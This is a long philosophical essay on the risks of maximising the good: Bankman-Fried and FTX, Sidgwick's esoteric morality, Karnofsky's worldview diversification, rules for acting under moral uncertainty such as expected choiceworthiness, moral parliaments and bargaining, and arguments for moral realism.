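In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried first wanted to confirm that the second Earth would be out of reach of the first, because otherwise people might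 have settled it anyway and the game would not have added its value. He never plainly said yes, but when Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to an "enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02^*n*, and the chance that anything is left is 0.51^*n*.

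| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Number of Earths if every round is won | Chance that anything is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1,024 | about 1 in 840 |
| 50 | 2.7 | about 10^15 | about 1 in 400 trillion |
| 100 | 7.2 | about 10^30 | about 1 in 10^29 |

Playing ten rounds raises the expected value by 22% but almost certainly destroys the world. Someone who maximises expected value, and for whom two Earths are exactly twice as good as one, should still play an eleventh. However many rounds they plan, one more would be better by their standard, so no stopping point is best. If they never stop, they are certain to lose everything. The devil's trades raise a similar problem, but here most people would refuse any single round.

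Repeated bets look much better when many people make them separately. If 1,000 people each stake all their money on ten rounds at these odds, about one of them will finish with 1,024 times their original stake and the rest will have nothing. On average the group gains 22%. Bankman-Fried made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that people trying to help the world would end up over-represented among the most successful, and maybe also among the least. But a movement that looks for donors among the winners will find people who take enormous risks, and if it comes to depend on one of them, it could lose its funding when that person bets again.

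### Whether maximising was to blame

Bankman-Fried ran the exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and could not return its customers' money, because Alameda had been using their deposits to back its own trades. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for defrauding those customers (Confino, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, 2024). 80,000 Hours added a note to its interview with him saying that it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

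Bankman-Fried robbed his customers, possibly because he was trying to maximise the good. He was a committed utilitarian before he had heard of effective altruism, and he had said publicly that he was willing to risk everything for a slightly higher expected value. Early in 2023, Ord thought it looked increasingly as if Bankman-Fried had been a naive utilitarian, someone who tries to calculate the best act each time and dismisses the rules that more careful utilitarians rely on.

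By June, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, Ord was less sure. Bankman-Fried had unusual moral beliefs and committed an unusually large fraud, but this doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the fraud. Ord thought Bankman-Fried's pride, and his shame at losing a fortune that people admired him for, might explain a good deal. There was also evidence that people at the company took stimulants, which can make people more willing to take risks. Wiblin pointed out that other financial firms have had similar scandals without any moral philosophy.

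Ord also doubted that utilitarianism would recommend the bets. Effective altruists already had a lot of money, so each extra dollar would have done less good than the one before. Suppose the good a fortune does rises with its square root. Doubling the fortune then does only 41% more good, and staking all of it on an even-money bet makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 71%. At 51%, a maximiser would refuse the first round. Bankman-Fried was also risking the reputation of the movement and other people's savings.

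The case is weak evidence that maximising leads people to commit fraud, but better evidence about how well the idea restrains them. Someone who wants money for themselves can eventually have enough, while someone who wants it to save lives can always think of more lives to save, and can tell themselves that the customers' losses are small by comparison. Ord believes the movement may have made this easier by giving an ambitious donor a sympathetic audience and a good reputation. He also insists that using the deposits would have been wrong even if the bets had paid off and every customer had been repaid, a claim that is harder for a strict maximiser to make.

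### Rules with secret exceptions

Utilitarians have long replied that honesty and cooperation help with almost any aim, so a sensible maximiser will follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating. Even Bankman-Fried followed a rule about food instead of judging each meal separately. He told Cowen he had no objection in principle to eating animals that had lived happy lives, but working out which ones had was too much effort at every meal, so he ate no meat. He had tried for six months to cut down case by case and failed.

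It is hard to say what someone should do when breaking a rule really would be better and nobody would find out. Sidgwick faced this problem more frankly than most in *Methods of Ethics*. He was untroubled by exceptions that everybody could make. If it is all right to lie to someone who asks how you voted in a secret ballot, it is all right for everybody, and we can adopt a more complicated rule. He found it harder to deal with a person who thinks that breaking a rule is right only because few others will do the same.

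Sidgwick compares lying when it is useful with choosing not to have children. It would be a catastrophe if everyone remained childless, but an individual may choose to, because plenty of other people want families and will go on wanting them. People's reluctance to lie, by contrast, rests on their belief that lying is wrong, and it would fade if they all agreed that anyone may lie when it is useful. So in a society of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie by counting on everyone else's honesty. In the actual world someone occasionally might, because most people's honesty doesn't depend on utilitarian reasoning.

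Sidgwick concluded from this that it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, or to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He admitted that this was paradoxical. Since most people would behave worse if they believed it, he argued, the doctrine "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He thought such cases must be very rare, and he warned that concealment damages a person's own habit of telling the truth. Philosophers call this kind of morality esoteric.

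The philosopher Bernard Williams mocked Sidgwick's defence of secrecy as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences from which British governors ruled the colonies. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that if only consequences matter, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what one could not advocate in public. They add that this helps to explain how consequentialism could be correct even though we disapprove of some acts it implies are right.

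They may well be right about what consequentialism implies, but this makes it harder to answer Karnofsky by appealing to honesty. In the example of the two camps, each must trust the other to keep its word even when it could gain by breaking it. If the second camp knows that the first accepts Sidgwick's doctrine, it has reason to doubt everything the first camp promises or claims, including that such cases are rare. Keeping the doctrine secret would prevent this doubt only until someone in the second camp read about it in the book.

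### Williams and Parfit on theories nobody should follow

Williams also made a more general objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 debate with Smart. He describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. George is deeply opposed to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian will probably tell him to take it. Williams objects mainly to the reasoning behind this answer, which treats George's deepest convictions as one more item to be weighed. On his view, a person who has to drop their convictions whenever the total comes out differently has lost their integrity, so maximisers also put their own characters at risk.

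A utilitarian can answer that people with firm commitments do more good, so George should keep his. Williams thought this answer only turned the problem into a conflict within the person. Williams (2009) argues in *The point of view of the universe* that Sidgwick's theory requires an impartiality that people can reach only by standing apart from the dispositions that make them who they are. They would have to value honesty for its own sake in daily life but see it as a mere means when they theorised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought our ethical life is too untidy for any systematic theory to capture.

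Parfit discussed the extreme case in *Reasons and Persons*. A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should stop believing it, because believing it makes things go worse by its own standard. Parfit argued that this would not show the theory to be false. He imagined that Satan rules the universe and makes anyone who believes the true theory suffer for it. The theory would still be true, because the effects of believing it don't determine whether it is true.

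Karnofsky's argument is about what people should aim at. If Parfit is right, a utilitarian could accept all of it, so it can't refute utilitarianism, and it isn't meant to. But then utilitarianism gives people very little guidance. Williams suggested that the world might contain the most happiness if hardly anybody were a utilitarian, and left his readers to decide whether this made the theory unacceptable or merely meant that no one ought to accept it. It would also be a practical problem if everyone forgot the theory and kept only the rules, because nobody would notice when a rule had stopped doing good.

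### Whether uncertainty already makes people moderate

Another reply is that Karnofsky's argument counts against overconfidence rather than maximising. A maximiser who took moral uncertainty seriously would consider how much harm an act does according to other moral views, and would stop before that harm became too great. Ord makes a similar point with the example of killing a million people to save a million and one. For a utilitarian this is only as good as saving one life, but on nearly every other view it is monstrous, so someone with any doubts about utilitarianism should refuse. Ord says he found this a relief, because he no longer felt bound to follow a plausible theory in the cases where he trusted it least.

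In the example of the five projects, suppose a point on one view matters as much as a point on the other. Someone who finds the two views equally likely should then stop after three projects, someone who is 90% sure that only happiness counts should stop after four, and someone who is more than about 97% sure should carry out all five. Uncertainty therefore does little to restrain people who are nearly sure of their view, as people willing to sacrifice everything for one good tend to be.

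The restraint also disappears if one view puts the stakes high enough. If the values in the happiness column were a million times larger, even someone who gave that view only a 1% chance of being right should carry out all five projects. Karnofsky says he has met people who reason like this. They admit that utilitarianism might be wrong, but they then calculate expected value across moral views, and the enormous number of future people still determines the result. They may not be justified in putting both views on one scale. That is a hard question, and until someone answers it, moral uncertainty does not guarantee moderation.

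### Too much ambition or too little

Most people are in no danger of doing too much good. They give little, seldom compare charities, and the people around them tell them this is fine. A warning about maximising could discourage the few who might do more.

Ord's own figures suggest how much good could be lost that way. Of the 108 ways of improving health in poor countries that he studied, a typical one cost about $300 for each extra year of healthy life. Some were ten times as effective, and a few were a hundred times as effective. He calculated that someone who gave 10% of their income instead of 1%, and chose charities ten times as effective, would do 100 times as much good.

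This is a strong argument for ambition, and following it doesn't require anyone to lie, neglect their children or gamble with the world's future. But it also shows that moderation means doing less good. A donor who already gives 10% could in principle do up to ten times as much good by giving away everything, so stopping at 10% could give up a far larger share of the possible good than stopping at 90% of the possible happiness in the table. Stopping is justified because the donor has other things to care about, and perhaps because very few people could keep up anything more demanding.

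Some effective altruists say they were never committed to maximising. MacAskill defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. On this definition, people maximise only when they compare uses of the resources they have set aside, and the definition doesn't specify how much they should set aside. MacAskill also tentatively understands the good as everyone's wellbeing counted equally, because if any view of the good were allowed, a white supremacist could qualify as an effective altruist.

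David Manheim goes further and thinks effective altruists have already done harm by maximising too much. Around 2014, some who might have become computer science professors decided to earn money for charity instead, and effective altruists later wished they had more such professors. Manheim would like people to treat doing good more like exercise, which nearly everyone thinks is worthwhile but very few try to maximise. A critic replied that the best opportunities are so much better than the rest that funding one of the top 1% may do more good than funding two from the top 10%, and that people find the best ones only by looking for them.

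Both could be right, because they are discussing different choices. Searching hard for the best malaria charity puts very little else at risk, and the result is good on almost every moral view. MacAskill's definition fits that case well. It offers less protection when someone has set aside their whole life for maximising, or is deciding what to fill a galaxy with, because very little is then left out of the maximising.

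### Moderation as a policy

Karnofsky sets a similar limit on maximising. When two options are much alike, he wants to help more people rather than fewer. But he doesn't accept that every option can be measured on one scale, with preventing malaria, helping chickens on factory farms and making sure that future people exist all competing for the same dollar. In Vox's *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*, an interview after FTX collapsed, he defended doing the most good as an idea that works in moderation and alongside other values.

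At Open Philanthropy he put this into practice by dividing the money between worldviews, meaning broad outlooks on what matters, and looking for excellent projects within each. Utilitarians who wanted all the money to go to the long-term future objected. He told Wiblin that he had heard all their arguments and become much more sympathetic, but was still less than half convinced, so he would put less than half of a large sum towards their view. He would also keep certain moral rules without asking each time whether doing so leads to better results.

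Karnofsky argues that utilitarians who ask why he doesn't simply fund the best thing bear the burden of proof. Everyone, including utilitarians, relies on an inner sense of right and wrong to judge thought experiments. He feels it would be wrong to abandon farm animals, which he thinks his grants have helped enormously, to fund a few more researchers studying future risks. Utilitarians can reply that this inner sense once led people to approve of slavery, and that Jeremy Bentham used utilitarian reasoning to defend animals and gay people long before most people did. Karnofsky agrees that common sense has a terrible record. He thinks this is a good reason to question it, but not enough reason to base every decision on a single theory.

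Dividing the money among worldviews limits the damage any one mistaken view can do, but the projects can still undo each other's work, and someone still has to decide which worldviews deserve a share and how large each should be. Karnofsky admits that his ethics is partly arbitrary. The policy may also make less difference than it seems to. By 2023 he and Wiblin both thought that several worldviews were converging on AI, because anyone who expects it to transform the world within a few decades has reason to work on it, whether they care most about future generations, poverty or animals. That agreement depends on the facts staying as they are, and Wiblin called it a temporary and suspicious coincidence.

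## Choosing when unsure which moral view is right

When Karnofsky divided his grants among worldviews, he had to judge how much each should get. Some philosophers hope that a general rule could replace such judgements. They study moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about facts. Such a rule starts from a person's credences, meaning how likely they think each view is to be right, and from what each view implies about their options.

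In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare several such rules using the case of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then the linguine with clams, then the lentil curry. She divides her credence among four moral views. Three require her to maximise welfare but differ about whose welfare counts, and the fourth forbids eating pork.

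| | Only humans count (40%) | Vertebrates count (30%) | All animals count (10%) | No pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

If Kira acts on the view she finds most likely, she orders the pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. If only humans count, she loses a little pleasure by ordering the lentils. If pigs count too, the pie involves the mistreatment and slaughter of an animal that matters. So the lentils look like the sensible choice, although she has only 30% credence in views that permit them.

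### Expected choiceworthiness

The most popular rule does take the stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness on a view is a number for how strongly that view supports choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is

Σ *p* × *CW*,

where *p* is your credence in each view and *CW* is the option's choiceworthiness on that view. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. Suppose the three meals give Kira 3, 2 and 1 points of pleasure, which count on the three welfare views. Eating pork costs 100 points on every view that objects to it, and eating clams costs 20 points on the view that counts all animals. The pie then scores −57.6, the clams −0.4 and the lentils 0.8.

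MacAskill and Ord argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) that people should maximise expected choice-worthiness whenever they can, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule at book length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The rule is attractive mainly because it handles doubts about morality in the same way as expected value handles doubts about facts.

It also has the same weakness. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. In the room on the right, one person has collapsed and will die without help. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is only an even chance that they are at home. The robot gives 99% credence to utilitarianism, which favours the left room because two people are in danger there on average. It gives 1% to a view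 on which rescuing someone in plain danger is an absolute duty. The utilitarian scores are −1 for left and −2 for right, and the scores on the other view are −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are

left: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

right: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98,

so the robot goes right. With these numbers it would do so even if its credence in the absolute duty were only about one in 9,000. Szabo and colleagues prove that the rule is always open to this. Whatever views you start with, and however little credence you give to a new one, the new view can determine your choice if its stakes are high enough. Newberry and Ord's example is a view on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who gave it almost no credence might still have to plan their life around it.

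Szabo and colleagues suggest a remedy similar to tail discounting. Before averaging an option's scores, you drop the highest and lowest, up to a set share of your credence, such as 10%. The 1% view then has no effect and the robot goes left. But a view with slightly more than 10% can still determine the choice. Using the median score instead prevents domination, but it ignores every other view once one has more than half your credence. If you were 51% sure that an act was slightly better than the alternative and 49% sure that it was an atrocity, you would have to do it.

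### No common scale

These calculations assume that a point on one view is worth as much as a point on another. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, shows how hard this assumption is to justify. Suppose you are unsure whether the total view or the average view is right, and an act would add 5 units to total happiness but lower average happiness by 2. To weigh the gain against the loss, you need to know how many units of total happiness are worth one unit of average happiness. Neither view provides that number, because on each only one of the two quantities matters.

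The difficulty is general, because a view's numbers represent how it ranks outcomes and gambles, and many sets of numbers represent the same ranking, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. Multiplying the robot's utilitarian scores by 1,000 wouldn't change the behaviour of a robot that was certain of utilitarianism. But for the uncertain robot, left now scores −1,090 and right −1,990, so it goes left. Szabo and colleagues assume that the two views share a scale. Without that assumption, we can't tell whether the 1% view dominates.

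Putting the stakes of different moral views on one scale requires an intertheoretic comparison. A common method is normalisation, which treats some chosen difference in value as equally large on every view. For example, we could give each view's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. But then adding a terrible option that nobody would choose could shrink the differences between the other options' scores on one view, and so change which of them wins overall.

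Tarsney thinks that sceptics about such comparisons overstate the problem, because views that share enough principles often provide grounds for precise comparisons. That helps Kira compare the three welfare views, but it helps her less with the ban on pork. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, raises a deeper doubt by proving that, on very minimal assumptions about what counts as a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

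### Three views of one gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of scale matters for the far future. They imagine someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views. On the first, value is unbounded in both directions. On the second, it is bounded above and below. On the third, there is a limit on how good things can be but not on how bad. With extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, they suppose the following values:

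| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

There are two options. The safety-focused one has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. Using the averages, they score

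safety: 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.53

upside: 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3,334) = −333.

By this calculation, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. It scores 0.6 on each of the first two views, so its low overall score comes entirely from the third. If you split the rest of your credence equally between the first two views, the upside-focused option would come out ahead only when you gave the third less than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right. One view again determines the choice, even though the calculation looks like a cautious compromise.

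Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 assumes that the difference between them is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this assumption because it makes a view's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, the best feasible future is then over a billion times better. If its score stays at 1, the score of any good of a fixed size falls to less than a billionth of what it was. Someone choosing between the same two acts as before would then have to almost ignore the unbounded view, just because there was more to gain than they had realised.

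One alternative, variance normalisation, starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for how the future might go. It then rescales each moral view's values so that they are equally spread out under that prior. This is meant to ensure that no view has higher stakes than another in general, though one may in a particular choice. If the prior gives the best future a probability of 10%, common-sense utopia 50%, extinction 39.5% and the worst future 0.5%, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that safety scores slightly higher than the upside-focused option, by 0.66 to 0.64. The result depends on the prior. If all four futures are equally likely, the upside-focused option scores higher, by 0.46 to 0.35.

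Moorhouse and MacAskill's other alternative is to compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about bad things, since on both, twice as much suffering is twice as bad. So the worst future should have the same score on both, which means multiplying every score on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two bounded views seem to agree about good things, so their scores can stay the same. The best future is now worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on the other two, while common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others. This result is attractive because it implies that all three views roughly agree about a good future of familiar size and disagree about how much better things could get.

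It also reverses the ranking:

| How the views share a scale | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction at 0, best future at 1 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Equal variance (10%, 50%, 39.5%, 0.5%) | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Comparison in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

(Scores can be compared only within a row.) The same person, with the same credences, should now accept a 10% chance of the worst feasible future, because the unbounded view outweighs the other two. You should choose the upside-focused option if you give the unbounded view more than about 8% of your credence and split the rest equally between the two bounded views.

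### Why unbounded views loom larger

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider variance normalisation and comparison in pairs the most plausible methods. Under both, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. When every option is better than extinction, most of the difference between the options therefore comes from the unbounded view. Someone who is unsure whether value has a limit should then act much as if it had none, and most futures will fall far short of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill are tentative about this conclusion because they find intertheoretic comparisons "very thorny".

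When an option could turn out terribly, views on which badness has no limit also strongly affect the choice. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a rough personal estimate that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. The strictest suffering-focused views give bad things far more weight than this, but the estimate is still high enough to change many decisions.

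There is also an argument that unbounded views should have very little influence in a world as small as ours. If advocates of the different views agreed how to divide influence before knowing what the universe was like, those with unbounded views would want most of their influence in the worlds where they could create the most value, perhaps infinitely much. In exchange, they would gladly give up their say in a world like ours. MacAskill mentions this argument in a footnote without answering it. It shows that even a fair division of influence could give opposite results, depending on when it is made.

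Forethought warns about variance normalisation and about the method that fixes the scale by treating some ordinary difference, such as whether someone stubbed their toe today, as equally important on every view. If you are unsure how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest, both methods bring back the problem of ever larger gaps, and the expected value of the best uses has no finite limit. Forethought takes this as a sign that the methods give too much weight to views with an extreme upside. If so, someone who uses either method to justify aiming for the very best future is basing that decision on the most extreme view they can think of.

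### Acting on a favourite view

One response to these problems is to stop comparing stakes and act on the view you find most likely, as Kira would if she ordered the pie. A view with tiny credence then can't determine what you do. But the rule depends on how we count views. Suppose you are 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is right and 10% sure of egoism, the view that you should care only about yourself. If you divide the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%, and egoism becomes the most likely view. You might then have to do something you are 90% sure is wrong.

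Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this, because all ten versions can support the same option. It still ignores the stakes, which can do damage over a series of choices. Suppose you give equal credence to three views and face three separate proposals. Each proposal gains 1 point on two of the views and loses 3 on the third, which is a different view each time. Each proposal is probably permissible, so you accept all three. On every view, you have then gained 2 points and lost 3, so you would have done better to refuse them all.

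Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that acting on a favourite theory can also lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory you take seriously. The same is true of several other methods that avoid comparing value across theories, including variance normalisation.

### A parliament of views

Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. A delegate can give way on minor matters in exchange for support on important ones. If you gave 90% credence to egoism and 10% to the total view, you might donate part of your income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom thought this would avoid the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of letting one favourite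 view decide everything.

In an ordinary vote, delegates with 51% of the seats could ignore the rest. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord keep this feature. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with small groups, since any vote against it might decide the outcome. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so you never end up doing something that hardly any delegate supported.

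Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose option A scores 10 on one view and 0 on another, option B scores 0 and 10, and option C scores 6 on both. C has the highest expected choiceworthiness only if neither view has more than one and a half times the weight of the other, counting both credence and scale. If C scored 4 on both, it would never have the highest. The delegates could still agree on C in either case. But when C scores 4, they might do better to toss a coin between A and B, which would give each view 5 on average. So how moderate the parliament is depends partly on whether it may choose by lottery.

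The main objection is that its decisions can be circular. Suppose three views have equal numbers of delegates. From best to worst, the first view's ranking is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Voting on each decision separately can also lead the delegates to accept the three bad proposals from the earlier example. They could avoid this by settling every decision of your life in a single session, but nobody could work out what they would agree on. Newberry and Ord think some such defect is almost unavoidable for any method that escapes fanaticism, because the devil's trades leave only recklessness, timidity and giving up transitivity. They suggest looking into timid methods too.

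### Bargaining and dividing

A parliament needs rules, and nobody agrees on the best ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the votes with a formula that economists use for bargaining. Let *u* be an option's score on a view, *d* the score on that view if there is no agreement, and *p* your credence in the view. You choose the option, or the lottery between options, that makes the product of

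(*u* − *d*)^*p*

across all the views as large as possible. Multiplying every score on one view by 1,000 does not change which option wins, so the method needs no common scale and large numbers alone can't take over. It also tends to favour compromises. If A scores 10 and 0, B scores 0 and 10, C scores 7 and 7, and failing to agree scores 0 on both, C wins whenever your credence in each view is between 30% and 70%.

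The bargaining method's answer depends on what would happen without an agreement, but moral views do not really negotiate. Suppose you have equal credence in two views and can divide 10 points between them however you like. If both would get 0 without an agreement, each gets 5. If the first would get 4 anyway, it gets 7 and the second gets 3. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several starting points, including the worst score available on each view and the result of following one view chosen at random, but find no obvious reason to prefer one of them. They tentatively conclude that the method is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

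*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which representatives of each view start with a share of your resources proportional to your credence in it and may then make deals. If you had $1 million and split your credence 60–40 between helping people today and protecting future generations, their representatives would start with $600,000 and $400,000. This is close to Karnofsky's policy, and it prevents a view with 1% credence from taking more than 1% of the money. But that view's share stays at 1% whether the view implies that the world faces an emergency or that things are mostly fine. Some choices also can't be divided. A government offered the upside-focused gamble has to accept or reject it on everyone's behalf.

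### Whether moral uncertainty should matter at all

Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden, think the question behind all these methods is mistaken. They accept that uncertainty about facts can affect what you should do. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Alice packs waterproofs because it may well rain, which is a sensible choice even if it stays dry. The objectors deny that moral uncertainty works the same way. Suppose a slave owner is 95% sure that slavery is permissible and would lose a fortune by freeing the people he owns. On any of these methods, his confidence counts to some extent in favour of keeping them enslaved. The objectors would say that he ought to free them and that his confidence is one of his moral faults.

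This is a powerful point about how we should judge the slave owner, and a good reason not to treat any formula's result as an excuse. It helps less if someone doesn't know whether eating meat is wrong, or whether a huge population would be better than a small one. Telling them to act on the true view is like telling Alice to pack for the actual weather. They still have to choose, and it seems reasonable to be more careful about acts that may be very wrong. But anyone who turns to these methods will also be unsure which method is right, and in the three-view example the choice of method determines whether they should play safe or gamble with the whole future.

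## The case that value is objective

Someone who is unsure whether value has a limit assumes that the question has an answer. Moral realists think it does. On their view, a civilisation could fill its galaxy with the wrong things and never find out, even if everyone in it approved. Realists disagree about what makes moral claims true. Naturalists think moral facts are natural facts, like facts about health, while non-naturalists think they are unlike any fact science could discover.

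### Moral facts as natural facts

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) starts from human needs. People need food and medical care, and probably also friendship, art and some control over their own lives. In moderation these goods support one another, and arrangements such as democracy and wide access to education help hold them together. Boyd identifies moral goodness with this cluster of goods and whatever keeps it stable. Finding out what belongs in the cluster is an empirical task, which societies carry out partly by experiment. Boyd thinks, for example, that people could not see the full moral peculiarity of slavery until they had learned from the first democracies.

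Peter Railton (1986) argues in *Moral Realism* that rightness is a kind of social rationality. He defines it by what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. When a society falls short of this standard, the groups whose interests it ignores tend to become discontented, whether or not anyone believes the society is unjust. Their unrest puts pressure on everyone else to take more account of them. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for the vote. He doesn't claim that this pressure always succeeds, and points out that plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for centuries.

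Both accounts have difficulty with the far future. Railton notes that future generations cannot mobilise, so any pressure on their behalf has to come from people alive now who care about them. The goods in Boyd's cluster occur together only under certain conditions, and people who could design minds could supply pleasure without friendship or knowledge. Boyd accepts that a word for a cluster has no definite application in some cases, and that some hard moral questions may therefore have no answer. One of these could well be whether a galaxy of blissful minds would be good.

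Moore thought he could refute every view of this kind. As *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* explains his argument, if "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But the question is sensible, and Moore thought it would be just as sensible for any other natural property. Naturalists reply that two words can differ in meaning and still pick out the same thing. For example, people could sensibly ask whether water was H2O until chemists found out that it was.

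That seems a good answer to Moore, but it leaves open why anyone should care about the property. Railton discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks his word whenever it suits him. The knave can admit that he is acting unjustly and ask why that should matter to him. Railton accepts that the knave may have no reason to behave better.

A similar problem arises between communities. Suppose we use "good" for Boyd's cluster and another community uses it for total pleasure. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Justin Clarke-Doane agrees with the philosopher Timothy Williamson that both communities could be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. But Clarke-Doane doesn't think this settles what to do. The two communities could compete for the same galaxies, each trying to build the future it calls good, without either making a factual mistake.

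### Moral facts of their own kind

Non-naturalists want moral facts to settle what to do. *What is Moorean Non-naturalism* quotes Russ Shafer-Landau's claim that moral facts are "different in kind from any other". Parfit held that truths about what we ought to do or believe are irreducibly normative. If agony is bad in this sense, everyone, including the knave, has a reason to prevent it.

It is hard to say exactly what non-naturalism denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* suggests treating natural facts as those known scientifically, but adds that philosophers cannot agree on which methods are scientific. Non-naturalism was also out of favour for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, many philosophers believed that Moore had refuted naturalism but could not believe his alternative either, so they gave up on objective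 moral truth. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) describe how non-naturalism was discarded in the mid-twentieth century and then, to many people's surprise, revived. Parfit tried to make it less mysterious by denying that moral truths need strange objects to make them true, but this does not explain how creatures like us could have come to know those truths.

### Why believe in moral facts

Some moral claims seem as certain as anything we believe. If a philosophical argument implies that there is nothing bad about agony, most people will be more certain that the argument is wrong than they are of any of its premises. But an anti-realist can agree that agony is bad, and say this is because everyone who feels it wants it to stop. We can therefore be certain that agony is bad without being certain whether its badness depends on what people want.

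Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he will hate the pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought, and most people would agree, that the man has a strong reason to choose the ache, whatever he wants now. The example counts strongly against the view that our reasons depend only on our present desires. It is weaker evidence for realism, since the man's reason might come from what he will want on Tuesday.

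Realists also argue that we can't reject moral reasons without also rejecting reasons for belief. Nobody can see or weigh the fact that we ought to believe what the evidence supports, and people often disagree about what it supports. If problems like these show that there are no moral reasons, they seem to show that there are no reasons for belief either. But an anti-realist who wants to convince us has to offer reasons to believe that there are no moral facts. If there are no reasons for belief, we have no reason to accept the anti-realist's conclusion.

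Railton makes a related comparison in reply to A. J. Ayer, who held that people can argue about moral questions only if they presuppose some system of values. Railton argues that the same is true of scientific questions, because no amount of evidence can force someone to accept a theory regardless of their aims. An anti-realist may accept that science and morality are alike in this way. Nearly everyone needs accurate beliefs to get what they want, so reasons for belief could depend on our aims and still be much the same for everybody, whereas people's aims for the far future differ enormously.

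Many philosophers believe in numbers because science cannot do without them. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, David Enoch argues that we have the same kind of reason to believe in normative truths, because deliberation cannot do without them. Someone deciding whether to become a doctor or a musician is trying to work out which choice makes more sense, and that presupposes that one choice could be better than the other.

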